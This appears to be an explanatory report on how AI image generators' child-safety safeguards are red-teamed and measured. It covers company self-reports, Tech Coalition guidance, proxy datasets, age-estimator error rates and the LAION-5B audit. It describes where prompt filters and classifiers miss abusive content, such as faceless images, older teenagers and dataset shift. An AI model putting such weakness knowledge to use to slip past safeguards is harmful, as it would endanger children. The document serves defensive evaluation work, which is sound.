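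A company can test its prompt filter, one layer of the safeguard, with text alone. Suppose a tester disconnects the image generator and sends the filter 1,000 written requests that should all be blocked. If 30 get through, the filter's miss rate is 3%, and no image has been created. The tester still doesn't know whether later layers would have stopped those 30. Invoke ran a similar test before replacing its prompt-monitoring system, comparing the new system with the old one.

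Disconnecting the generator also reduces the legal risk. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. A tester who sends the same 1,000 requests to a live generator might therefore be breaking the law even if the generator refuses every one.

Developers can also reduce the risk before testing by keeping images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. For open-source models, Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask developers to make "best efforts" not to train on both, presumably because a developer cannot filter requests once other people run the model themselves. For models built to make people look younger, the two organizations recommend training on no adult sexual content at all.

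Portnoff and Simpson describe how two signatories approach this. Metaphysic uses automated detection to separate sexual content from depictions of children. It reports about 95% accuracy for its sexual-content detectors and says its age-estimation tools generally do worse. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image data, so it doesn't have to judge age and its staff don't have to look at the material.

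Outside experts can help with any of these tests because they know how offenders behave, but hiring them does not make an illegal test legal. Anthropic commissions some of its tests from outside specialists, and Thorn sells child-safety red-teaming to AI companies.

### What the companies have reported

The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn collected most of the information through a survey and did not audit the answers. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI relied on reports they had already published, so the report has no stress-testing entry for them. Civitai and Invoke replied that they train no models of their own to test. The other six companies gave the following accounts.

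| Company | Stated practice | Figure given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red-teams all deployed models | 100% of models tested | Anything about image generation, which its models did not offer |
| Google | Adversarial testing of text, image, video and audio, as far as the law permits | Over 19,000 prompts developed; over 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024 | The number of failures, and the number of images |
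| Meta | Tests for violations close to CSAM, as far as the law permits | None | Any result |
| Metaphysic | No consistent red-teaming yet | Two trial exercises | Their results |
| Mistral AI | Automated tests of its own models, which do not generate images | 100% of newly hosted models assessed | Tests of the image generator it buys from Black Forest Labs |
| OpenAI | Red-teaming, further training and safety models, for all types of output | None | Any result |

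None of the six gave a failure rate. Google's 700,000 responses show that it runs a large programme, but not how many of those responses were failures. Meta said it believes its testing is "highly effective", but outsiders cannot judge this without the results. Anthropic's 100% is the share of its models that it tested and does not measure how they performed.

Several companies also reported how much abuse they had caught in ordinary use. Civitai counted 338,292 forbidden prompts and 191 AI-generated CSAM images, all of which it reported to NCMEC. These counts exclude the images that Civitai's filters missed, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Civitai also gave a measured accuracy of 75% to 80% for the models that check its generated images, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were misses.

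Invoke reported that its prompt monitor tends to block too much rather than too little, because it had not found a case where the monitor missed an abusive request. But Thorn noted that Invoke did not yet check its generated images for CSAM. A company that doesn't check its outputs is unlikely to discover which abusive prompts got through.

Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitative material. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to filtering for adult content, and that CSAM has features such filters may not recognise. The filters could miss, for example, images that sexualise a child without nudity.

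The signatories also promised to include child-safety information in the documents they publish about their models. Anthropic and Metaphysic said they had done so, while Thorn listed Civitai and Mistral AI as not yet having done so. OpenAI describes child-safety measures in some detail in its system cards for image and video products, and has published performance figures for its classifier that judges whether a person is under 18. Those figures cover only the age judgement, and the Images 2.5 card of September 2026 still gives no failure rate for minors.

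Kale and colleagues point out that publishing details of a model's safeguards can help offenders find the models that lack them. This is a good reason to withhold successful prompts and known weaknesses, but a weaker one to withhold the total number of attempts and failures on lawful test material, especially once the developer has fixed the failures.

### The Tech Coalition's guidance

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, published its red-teaming guide in July 2026. The guide recommends that tests be risk-based, realistic, expert-informed, rigorous, iterative and transparent. In practice, a company should start from how offenders could misuse its product, test in several languages and over several steps, and repeat the tests as the product and offenders' methods change. It should also write down its aims and criteria for judging outputs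 before it starts counting results.

The realism criterion is the hardest to meet. The Tech Coalition wants tests to reflect what offenders do, but where direct testing is illegal, it wants companies to use only lawful content. It accepts that this limits what a company can learn. It recommends that legal and child-safety experts decide together which risks the company can test directly and which need a lawful substitute.

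The guide is more useful on how to interpret the results. It explains that 500 harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. Neither Google nor Civitai has published enough to calculate such a rate. Google gave the number of responses but not the number of failures, and Civitai gave the number of illegal images it found but not the total it checked. The Tech Coalition also advises against comparing companies whose tests differ, which for now rules out ranking the signatories.

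It also separates manual tests from automated ones. A skilled person can find a new kind of failure but usually can't try enough requests to estimate how common it is. Automated tests can try a great many requests but may miss a new method of attack, so a company that wants to measure how often failures occur and find unfamiliar weaknesses needs both kinds of test.

A lawful test can produce an illegal image by accident, so the Tech Coalition tells companies to set up policies and reporting routes before they begin. It has also written a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. A company can use the template to state that an image came from a red-teaming exercise and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind. This helps NCMEC and the police decide which reports to look at first, but it gives the company no immunity. The template's existence suggests that red-teaming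 does sometimes produce this material.

### Protecting the testers

The Tech Coalition's guide does not discuss testers' wellbeing, but Thorn and All Tech Is Human warn that AI-generated CSAM can traumatise the people who see it, just as other CSAM can. They recommend a permanent support programme for red-teamers and training on child sexual abuse for anyone who will see the material. Companies often contract the testing out, and a tester employed elsewhere may not have access to the company's own support programme, so a company that hires an outside team should check what support that team gives its staff.

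Viewing images is only part of the strain on testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes red-teaming as a distinct kind of work, in which a person repeatedly plays a malicious user, imagines the harm and records it. Citing research by Zhang and colleagues, it lists moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own values), poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to threats among the possible effects. If this is right, testers who are spared the pictures by a text-only test still have to think and write like an offender.

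There is little evidence on red-teamers themselves. Most of what researchers know comes from content moderators, police and people who label data, and Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers as an open question. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) calls for social scientists to study the work alongside computer scientists, so that AI companies don't repeat the mistakes made with content moderation. Still, the harm to moderators is well enough documented that companies shouldn't wait for a separate study before protecting testers.

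Automation can reduce exposure by having software write requests and grade the responses. Review tools can also blur images until a person needs to see them. Kale and colleagues caution that human testers are still needed to find the unusual requests to which image generators are especially vulnerable, and that researchers have not yet evaluated how well the protective features work.

OpenAI reports that its staff review every flagged image and video, including those already matched to known CSAM, to reduce the burden on law enforcement. This probably gives the police better reports, but it exposes OpenAI's reviewers to more of the material.

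### From promises to standards

The main objection to the commitments is that outsiders cannot check whether the companies have kept them. Thorn's reporting process supports this objection, because its reports analyze the gap between what a company promised and what it did only if the company agreed to the analysis. The reports include such an analysis of stress-testing for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Of the four companies analyzed, only Metaphysic develops its own models for generating images or video. The companies that allowed more scrutiny therefore have more published failings, which gives the others little reason to allow the same.

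Thorn also has a commercial interest, because it sells red-teaming and detection tools to AI companies, and OpenAI uses its classifier. This doesn't make its reports wrong, and Thorn did publish unflattering findings about companies it works with, including Invoke, which uses Thorn's list of models built for abuse. But reports from an organization with no customers among the signatories would be more convincing.

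The earlier progress reports, which Thorn (2025) summarises, give mixed evidence on whether publicity changes behaviour. In July 2024 Thorn said Civitai needed to assess its generated images, and by January 2025 Civitai had introduced automated checks on them. But Metaphysic's lack of systematic red-teaming appeared as a gap in July 2024, October 2024, January 2025 and the annual report. In October 2024 both companies said other priorities had kept them from making progress since July. As of May 2026, Thorn's progress page still listed only the first annual report, so its record of the signatories stopped in April 2025.

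Thorn answers the objection by saying that the promises were always meant to lead to something firmer. Its strategy combines progress reports, advice to legislators, and work on technical standards, which would allow outside audits. *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn's review of the first year, also calls for independent evaluation and for partnerships between companies and public bodies that would make testing lawful.

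The most direct successor to the principles is a draft from IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard. Its P3462 project turns Safety by Design into a recommended practice for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models. IEEE approved the project on 21 March 2024, a month before the companies signed, and the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. In July 2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed it as a project with no publication year. Companies would not be obliged to follow the recommended practice even after it is published.

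Thorn also contributed to NIST's AI 100-4, a US guidance document on synthetic content, and to the European Union's code of practice under its AI Act. Thorn says its input helped secure provisions in the code for companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Mistral AI, one of the signatories, told Thorn that it was waiting for the Act's final details before settling its red-teaming process.

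Buyers could use the principles without waiting for legislation. Thorn's list of unfinished work for Mistral AI includes confirming what Mistral's image supplier, Black Forest Labs, has done to prevent CSAM. A government department or a large company could ask any supplier the same question and make the contract depend on the answer. It could also ask for the test plan, the number of attempts and failures on lawful material, and evidence that the supplier had fixed the problems it found.

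These routes answer much of the objection. An auditor working from a published standard could check that a company ran its tests, kept records, took legal advice and supported its staff, and could rerun the lawful tests to verify the figures. But no standard or contract can authorise an auditor to generate CSAM, so auditors could not measure the miss rate on illegal images without a change in the law.

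## Proxy datasets: testing the age judgement and the sexual-content judgement apart

An auditor who may not generate illegal images can still test parts of a safeguard with a proxy dataset, a set of lawful images or prompts that stand in for illegal ones. Ordinary photographs of children can test the safeguard's age judgement, and sexual images of adults can separately test its sexual-content judgement. The auditor then infers how the two judgements would work together on an illegal image, since the test includes none.

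Thorn and All Tech Is Human's footnote made the same separation for what a model can draw, and here it applies to what a classifier can recognise. Kale and colleagues report that this field has no public benchmark for detecting harmful prompts and outputs, and that most organisations cannot access CSAM. Each developer must therefore choose its own proxies, and the value of its test results depends largely on that choice.

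### Combining two detection rates

In the simplest design, the safeguard blocks a picture only if an age estimator detects someone under 18 and a separate classifier labels the picture sexual. If the estimator detects a share *a* of minors, the classifier detects a share *s* of sexual pictures, and their errors are independent, the safeguard should block *a* × *s* of the pictures that meet both conditions. With rates of 0.95 and 0.97, it would block about 92% of them and miss about 8%.

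The tester doesn't need to assume independence to get a useful answer. Out of 1,000 illegal pictures, the estimator would miss 50 and the classifier 30. If they never miss the same picture, 80 get through. If all 30 of the classifier's misses are among the estimator's 50, only 50 get through. The joint detection rate must therefore lie in this range:

*a* + *s* − 1 ≤ joint rate ≤ the smaller of *a* and *s*

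For 0.95 and 0.97, that is 0.92 to 0.95, whatever the dependence between the errors.

OpenAI's Images 2.0 results show how much dependence between layers mattered in one real system. Of the 685 forbidden images, the prompt filter alone would have caught 77.2% and the image classifier alone 87.3%. If their errors had been independent, the two layers together would have missed about 20 images, but they missed 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 misses, and the actual number was 58. Assuming independence therefore slightly underestimated the misses, though an age estimator and a sexual-content classifier might fail together more often or less often than these layers did.

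The catch rate also depends on the service's blocking rule. If the service blocks every sexual image, whatever the apparent age, it doesn't need the age estimator for this purpose and would catch 97% in the example. If it allows sexual images of adults, an error in either judgement lets the picture through.

### The shift between lawful and illegal images

The method's weakness is that the tester measured both rates on lawful images, but the formula requires the rates for illegal ones. For example, it requires the share of minors that the estimator would detect in illegal images. Statisticians call this difference between test data and real data dataset shift.

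If the estimator detects 95% of minors in ordinary photographs but only 70% in the unfamiliar images, the joint rate falls to between 0.67 and 0.70. If the other classifier also does worse, the range gets lower and wider.

| Age estimator detects | Sexual-content classifier detects | Joint rate if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
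| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

In the top row, not knowing how the errors are related leaves an uncertainty of three percentage points, while the fall in the estimator's rate moves the whole range down by 25 points. A better formula for the dependence between errors would therefore address the smaller problem.

Both rates are likely to fall. An age estimator's everyday training images mostly show children clothed, facing the camera and in ordinary places. Any sexual settings in its training data would have shown adults, so it may overestimate a child's age in such a setting. A classifier trained on adult pornography may rely on features of adult bodies. The question is an old one in police forensics, as the title of *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) suggests.

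Lawful data can at least show how sensitive an age estimator is to the type of picture. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report tests by the US standards agency NIST on four collections of official photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm's average error was 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Those collections show different populations, which may explain part of the gap. But another algorithm's average error rose from 3.0 years on immigration-office portraits to 4.5 years on border-crossing webcam pictures, and Hanaoka and colleagues treat those two collections as having the same demographics. All four collections show clothed people whom an official has asked to look at a camera. Illegal images probably differ from these photographs much more than the collections differ from each other.

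A tester can narrow the gap by making the lawful pictures more difficult. Everyday photographs with poor light, odd angles or partly hidden faces are closer to the images a safeguard has to classify in use. The tester can also have the generator draw ordinary clothed children, to match the style of the system's real outputs. If detection drops sharply as the pictures get harder, the developer has a clear warning. If it holds at 95% throughout, the safeguard is more likely to work on illegal images too, but only a body that may lawfully hold CSAM can check this directly.

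Proxy tests can show that a safeguard is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good. An age estimator that misses 30% of the children in clear, ordinary photographs is unlikely to do better on difficult ones. A regulator could reasonably set a minimum score on a proxy test, as long as nobody presents the score as the safeguard's real miss rate.

### What zero misses can prove

If a classifier misses none of 300 lawful pictures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%. This doesn't establish perfect detection because, as with repeated attempts on a generator, a rare failure may not have appeared yet.

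The limit is much looser for each group when the tester divides the pictures into groups. If the 300 pictures are split equally across two sexes and six regions of birth, each of the 12 groups has 25 pictures, and zero misses in a group still allows a miss rate of 11% there.

Small counts also affect comparisons between versions of a product. The failure rate in the sexual category fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Images 2.5, which would match a drop from four failures to one in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, so the apparent fourfold improvement may be due to chance.

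More pictures would fix this but not the shift. A larger collection of school portraits gives a more precise miss rate for school portraits.

### Choosing a cut-off age

An age estimator usually returns a number, so the service has to choose a cut-off below which it treats a person as a minor. A cut-off of 18 works badly for people close to that age. The table below shows the share of people that each cut-off would flag, assuming that the estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years.

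| True age | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 21 | Cut-off at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 17 | 63% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 22 | 9% | 37% | 84% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

With a cut-off at 18, the service misses 37% of 17-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 25 catches nearly all of them, but the service then treats 84% of 22-year-olds as children.

Shops that sell alcohol have the same problem, but they can check proof of age. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone who looks under 25 has to show it, so most adults lose only a little time. An image generator usually has no second check, because a generated person has no identity card and the person in an uploaded photograph may not know that someone uploaded it. The service has to block or allow the request based on the estimate alone.

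Even a more accurate estimator would probably miss many 17-year-olds. In November 2026 the lowest average error for 13- to 17-year-olds in NIST's tests was 1.45 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. If those errors were normally distributed and unbiased, their standard deviation would be about 1.8 years, and a cut-off at 18 would miss 29% of 17-year-olds.

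Real estimators are also biased. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* found that the algorithms in NIST's data generally tended to overestimate young people's ages, and that two of the most accurate ones markedly overestimated the ages of teenagers. If the estimator in the table guessed 1.5 years too high on average, it would flag only 43% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 18, instead of 63%. Average error does not reveal this bias, because it counts guesses of 14 and 20 for a 17-year-old as equally wrong, even though only the guess of 20 lets the picture through a safeguard.

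Some estimators return an age range instead of a single age, so the tester needs a rule for deciding who counts as a child. Creţu and colleagues took the midpoint of the range that Amazon's commercial service returns for each face, so a range of 15 to 23 would count as adult. Another tool, FairFace, returns age bands, and they counted everyone in the 10 to 19 band as a child, which means flagging 18- and 19-year-olds. With both tools, they classified each picture by the youngest person in it. This is sensible for safety, but a group photograph gives the estimator more chances to mistake an adult for a child.

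A company can also avoid the age judgement for some requests. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted all uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, whatever their age, and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors. A general restriction denies more users a feature they want, but it still works when a 17-year-old looks 20.

### NIST's evaluation of age estimators

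NIST runs the largest public test of age-estimation software. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months. NIST then runs it on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The accompanying records include each person's age, so the test doesn't rely on opinions about how old someone looks.

Age-estimation algorithms have become more accurate. In 2014 the best one was wrong by an average of 4.3 years on visa photographs. By November 2026, in a comparison that covered up to 61 algorithms, the lowest average error was 2.3 years across all ages. For children aged 12 and under it was 0.91 years, according to Biometric Update.

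NIST designed the evaluation for shops and websites that check a customer's age, but its Challenge 25 results also suit a proxy test because they give the share of minors whom an algorithm judges to be 25 or older. NIST calls these errors false positives because the algorithm wrongly accepts the person, but for a minor-detection safeguard they are misses. This table gives selected results for immigration-office portraits from the August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues. The figures for 17-year-olds are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

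| Algorithm | Misses, age 17 | Misses, boys 14 to 17 | Misses, girls 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| regula-000 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| yoti-003 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| roc-000 | 10.3% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 35.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% |
| hzailu-001 | 52.2% | 34.1% | 36.1% |

The normal-error model with a standard deviation of three years predicts that 0.4% of 17-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 25. The best algorithm in this edition passed almost five times that share, on good portraits with a plain background. Real errors include more large overestimates than the model allows for, so a developer should count misses directly rather than calculate them from an average error.

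The miss rate also depends on the ages in the test set. At this cut-off, the miss rate of roc-000 rises from 2.0% at age 14 to 10.3% at 17. A set with equal numbers of 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds would give 5.6%. A set of mostly small children would give a rate near zero, which the developer could truthfully publish as the miss rate for minors. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that an unbalanced set gives unrepresentative results. A published miss rate should therefore come with the ages of the children in the test set.

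Some developers have tried to avoid the cut-off problem by training software to classify people directly as over or under a given age. Hanaoka and colleagues found that these classifiers did no better than estimating age and comparing it with a threshold.

NIST also measures how accuracy changes with the number of pixels between the eyes, and Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results* reports that the algorithm with the lowest error on that test was not the overall leader. A company choosing an estimator for small background faces in generated scenes would find the resolution results more useful than the overall ranking.

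### Differences by sex, region and skin tone

An overall miss rate can hide a group that the safeguard protects poorly. In the August 2025 results, 30 of the 33 algorithms missed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys at an age cut-off of 25. For yoti-003, the rate for girls was seven times the rate for boys.

Differences by region of birth can be even larger. One algorithm, innovatrics-001, missed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average across the 12 groups. It missed about 17% of girls born in East Africa, 2% of boys born there and 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe. The group samples are small, but NIST gives the 17% figure a margin of four points either way, which is much smaller than the gap between these groups. Biometric Update's August analysis also found that leading algorithms tended to judge East African subjects older than they were.

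In the joint-rate formula, a miss rate of 17% means *a* is 0.83. With a sexual-content classifier at 0.97, the pair would catch 80% to 83% of pictures of girls in that group, compared with 92% to 95% at the average rate. These figures hold only if there is no dataset shift, so they probably overstate the protection.

Region of birth is a rough proxy for ethnicity and an even rougher one for skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to infer skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because they argue that an algorithm is likely to respond to many inherited facial features, such as jaw or cheekbone shape, and not only to skin. Their results therefore can't show how much of the East African gap comes from skin tone. To measure that, a developer would need pictures with reliable skin-tone labels, taken in comparable light.

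The newest algorithms seem to be narrowing these gaps. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were falling. But a safeguard may use an older estimator, and a customer can't tell from the outside which version the developer installed.

### OpenAI's classifier of minors in uploads

OpenAI has published one of the few measured results for a minor classifier inside an image generator. When it added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it blocked users from editing uploaded photographs of children. To enforce the rule, it built a classifier that labels each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child is classified as showing a child.

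OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier test on close to 4,000 images of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not. It reports recall, the share of a group that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right.

| Group | Images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 97% | 80% |
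| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 77.6% | 80% |

Recall of 97% means that the classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 children. A sample this size puts the true miss rate for similar pictures between roughly 2% and 4%. The adult row shows that the classifier failed to recognise more than a fifth of the adults as adults. OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children, which means fewer missed children but more misclassified adults, as in the cut-off table.

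The precision figure would not apply to ordinary use, because the test set had more children than adults, while most uploads to a commercial service probably show adults. For example, if 1,000 uploads showed 100 children and 900 adults, and the classifier flagged 97 of the children and 180 (20%) of the adults, only 35% of the 277 flagged pictures would show a child. Recall is better for comparing tests because it doesn't depend on the mix of children and adults, though it does depend on which children are in the set. A set with few 16- and 17-year-olds would make 97% recall easier to reach. The addendum doesn't break down the result by age, sex or skin tone.

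In the same document's separate test for erotic content, which used 364 conversations based on human red-teaming, the filters on prompts and outputs avoided a forbidden result in 97.1% of cases. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 97.9%. The 97.1% includes any conversations in which the generator never drew anything forbidden, so it isn't a detection rate and shouldn't be combined with the 97% into a joint rate of 94%.

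The upload classifier is also only one part of OpenAI's system. The addendum describes another classifier for sexual content involving minors, and a reasoning model that checks the finished picture. A model that assesses age and sexual content together might detect something that two separate classifiers miss, but testers can't fully evaluate it by testing the two judgements separately.

The system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no comparable result. The 2025 figures describe a classifier that OpenAI promised to improve, so they may no longer apply.

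### Research classifiers built from separate data

Academic researchers have used lawful substitutes for training as well as testing. Gangwar, González-Castro, Alegre and Fidalgo published one example, a system called AttM-CNN, in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2021. According to GVIS, their research group at the University of León in Spain, it detects CSAM by combining judgements about pornographic content and age group. The researchers introduced a new dataset for each judgement, called Pornographic-2M and Juvenile-80k. If the names reflect the number of images, the pornography set is 25 times as large as the juvenile set, which would fit the general difficulty of collecting pictures of children.

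The "attention" in the system's name means that the network gives more weight to the informative parts of a picture. "Metric learning" trains the network to place similar pictures close together and different ones far apart. Both can help a classifier separate neighbouring age groups, but neither provides information about a kind of picture missing from the training data.

In *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography*, a paper from Brazil, researchers first trained their networks on related problems for which they could lawfully collect many examples, then on examples of the real problem. This reduces the amount of illegal material needed but doesn't remove the need for it, so an ordinary company couldn't carry out the last stage.

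Researchers without access to illegal material have to stop before full validation. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a system that combines a face detector, an age estimator and a pornography classifier. Preliminary results show that it can process large numbers of images efficiently, but the researchers say it needs more validation before anyone uses it in practice. The same caution is fair for any system built this way, because high scores on separate public datasets are a reason to run a proper validation, not a substitute for it.

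### Drawings, generated people and images without a face

Most age data consists of photographs of real people, which leaves several kinds of picture poorly tested. OpenAI's upload classifier puts drawings in the group with no photorealistic person, so it doesn't separately classify whether a drawn figure is a child. The test figures suggest that it also sometimes labelled non-photorealistic pictures as photorealistic children. At the stated precision, about 270 of the pictures it gave that label were something else. Only about 206 adults could have been mistaken for children, so the remaining 60 or so pictures must not have been photorealistic.

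Drawings are also hard to label by age. An artist may give an adult large eyes and a small body, or say in a caption that a childlike figure is 25. A tester can ask several people to judge each figure's apparent age and report how often they disagree. Leaving out the disputed figures would raise the safeguard's score by removing the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Photorealistic generated people also lack a true age, but they are easier to collect. A developer can generate thousands of lawful portraits across a range of apparent ages. These portraits should supplement real photographs, not replace them, because their age labels come from either human opinion or the prompt. A prompt for a 16-year-old doesn't guarantee a picture that looks 16, so a tester who treats the prompted age as the true age will mix the generator's mistakes with the age estimator's.

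Pictures without a visible face are the most serious gap. For both FairFace and Amazon's service, Creţu and colleagues counted a picture with no detected face as containing no child. Something similar can happen in any system that estimates age from faces, unless its developer writes a different rule. If 20% of the relevant pictures show no face, and the estimator detects 95% of minors in the rest, its overall detection rate is 76%. If a sexual-content classifier detects 97% of the same pictures, both tools will flag between 73% and 76% of them. A benchmark of portraits would not reveal this gap, because every picture in it has a face.

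Researchers have tried to use evidence other than faces. One tool that Creţu and colleagues tested estimates age from bodies as well as faces, and reports no child only if it detects no face or body, or judges everyone it detects to be an adult. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) cites a system by Lehmann, Paziewski and Pacut that uses a person's silhouette. Testing such tools requires pictures that are more varied than portraits. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides captioned pictures that people labelled, so testers can check whether a tool finds a child without relying on another tool's labels.

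A developer can also set the system to block any picture the sexual-content classifier flags when it can't find a face or body from which to judge age. The joint rate for those pictures is then the classifier's own rate, but the service also blocks some lawful pictures of adults. Testers should report pictures in which the system finds no face or body separately, because leaving them out of the miss rate makes a tool look better the more often it fails to find anyone.

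### Consent and the children in the photographs

A proxy dataset for age needs pictures of real children, and using them may be wrong even when possessing them is legal. A parent who posts a birthday photograph hasn't agreed to its use in a test of abuse detection. The child may also object years later, even if the picture never leaves a secure server and the purpose is to protect other children.

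Suitable data is scarce. At a European workshop in March 2026, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics said that training an age estimator takes hundreds of thousands of facial images or more, and that concerns about children's privacy make a good set hard to compile (Biometric Update, *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*). Collecting pictures from the open web would be quick, but it would bypass consent and could bring illegal images into a set that the tester believes is lawful.

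Testers can also buy datasets from commercial suppliers. Unidata, a company in Dubai, sells a collection of more than 26,000 images of over 2,500 people aged 7 to 21, with pictures of the same person at different ages. Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging* calls these people participants but doesn't explain how they or their parents consented. A buyer should ask to see the consent forms and check whether they mention this kind of testing and allow participants to withdraw.

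NIST's evaluation relies on photographs that government agencies already held. Hanaoka and colleagues thank the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for permission to use them, but an agency's permission is different from the consent of a person photographed at a visa interview. NIST has one collection with a clearer origin. To test how steady an algorithm's age estimates are, it bought some of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost every day since 2000. Kalina was an adult selling his own work, an option that a child in a test set doesn't have.

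Developers send NIST their software in encrypted form and receive the scores, so they don't need copies of the photographs. A trusted body could test safeguards in the same way, using a collection of children's pictures that it holds itself. Developers would then have less opportunity to train on the test pictures, and a family that withdrew its consent would have to contact only one organisation.

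Adults could also donate dated photographs from their own childhoods. They can understand the purpose and consent for themselves, and the dates show how old they were. But volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer, and a scanned print from the 1990s looks little like a picture from a current phone or image generator. These photographs could therefore have the best consent but a larger dataset shift. Testers would need to measure the effect of that shift by comparing scores on these photographs with scores on a smaller set of recent ones, taken with the agreement of both parent and child.

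## Illegal images found in research datasets, and tests run by those who may hold them

A tester who collects proxy images from the open web may also collect illegal ones. Two audits, published in 2023 and 2025, found suspected CSAM in image datasets that researchers had been downloading for years. Both audits depended on an organisation that is legally allowed to view such material. The same kind of organisation can also test a classifier on illegal images for a developer who cannot legally hold them.

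### How Stanford audited LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with a caption and some technical data for each. The German non-profit LAION compiled it, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. The list contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them, including any illegal ones, from the original websites.

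Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined the dataset for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online services. His team was not allowed to view CSAM, so it designed a search that didn't require anyone at Stanford to look at the pictures. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, records Thiel's account of the steps:

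1. LAION's own software had scored each picture for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. The team began with the high scores, because PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, accepted only about five queries a second. At that speed, checking every link would have taken 37 years.
2. The team sent PhotoDNA the links. The service fetched and checked each picture itself, so Stanford did not have to download anything.
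3. The team passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's reporting line. C3P's analysts viewed the pictures, ruled out false matches and noted cases where they could not judge the age.
4. The team searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions of their content, and sent those links to PhotoDNA as well.
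5. To find CSAM that nobody had catalogued, the team ran Thorn's classifier on pictures that PhotoDNA had not flagged. C3P checked those with the highest scores.
6. The team also compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC, which required no pictures at all.

The fifth step probably carried the most legal risk, because the pictures had to pass through a temporary cloud system the team had set up. PhotoDNA had already removed the known CSAM, but the step was meant to find more.

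In one segment of the dataset, PhotoDNA matched 27 links, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The similarity search found 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. The 88 matches included only 43 distinct pictures, because some appeared up to eight times.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The other 2,218 may also include CSAM, because nobody can check a picture that has gone offline. The team reported the links to NCMEC and C3P to get the pictures removed, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

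Thiel argues in the report that these pictures probably had some influence on the models, and that repeated copies reinforce the likeness of particular victims. He does not conclude that the pictures gave the models their ability to produce CSAM, since a model can also combine separate concepts.

### LAION's recount

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because an earlier warning would have let LAION stop distributing the links sooner.

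LAION (2024) then rechecked the dataset with help from C3P and the IWF. It already had exact fingerprints of the original pictures, computed in early 2023 for another purpose, and compared them with three sets of hashes. It also checked the links, which produced one more match.

| Source of the hashes | Image hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
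| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

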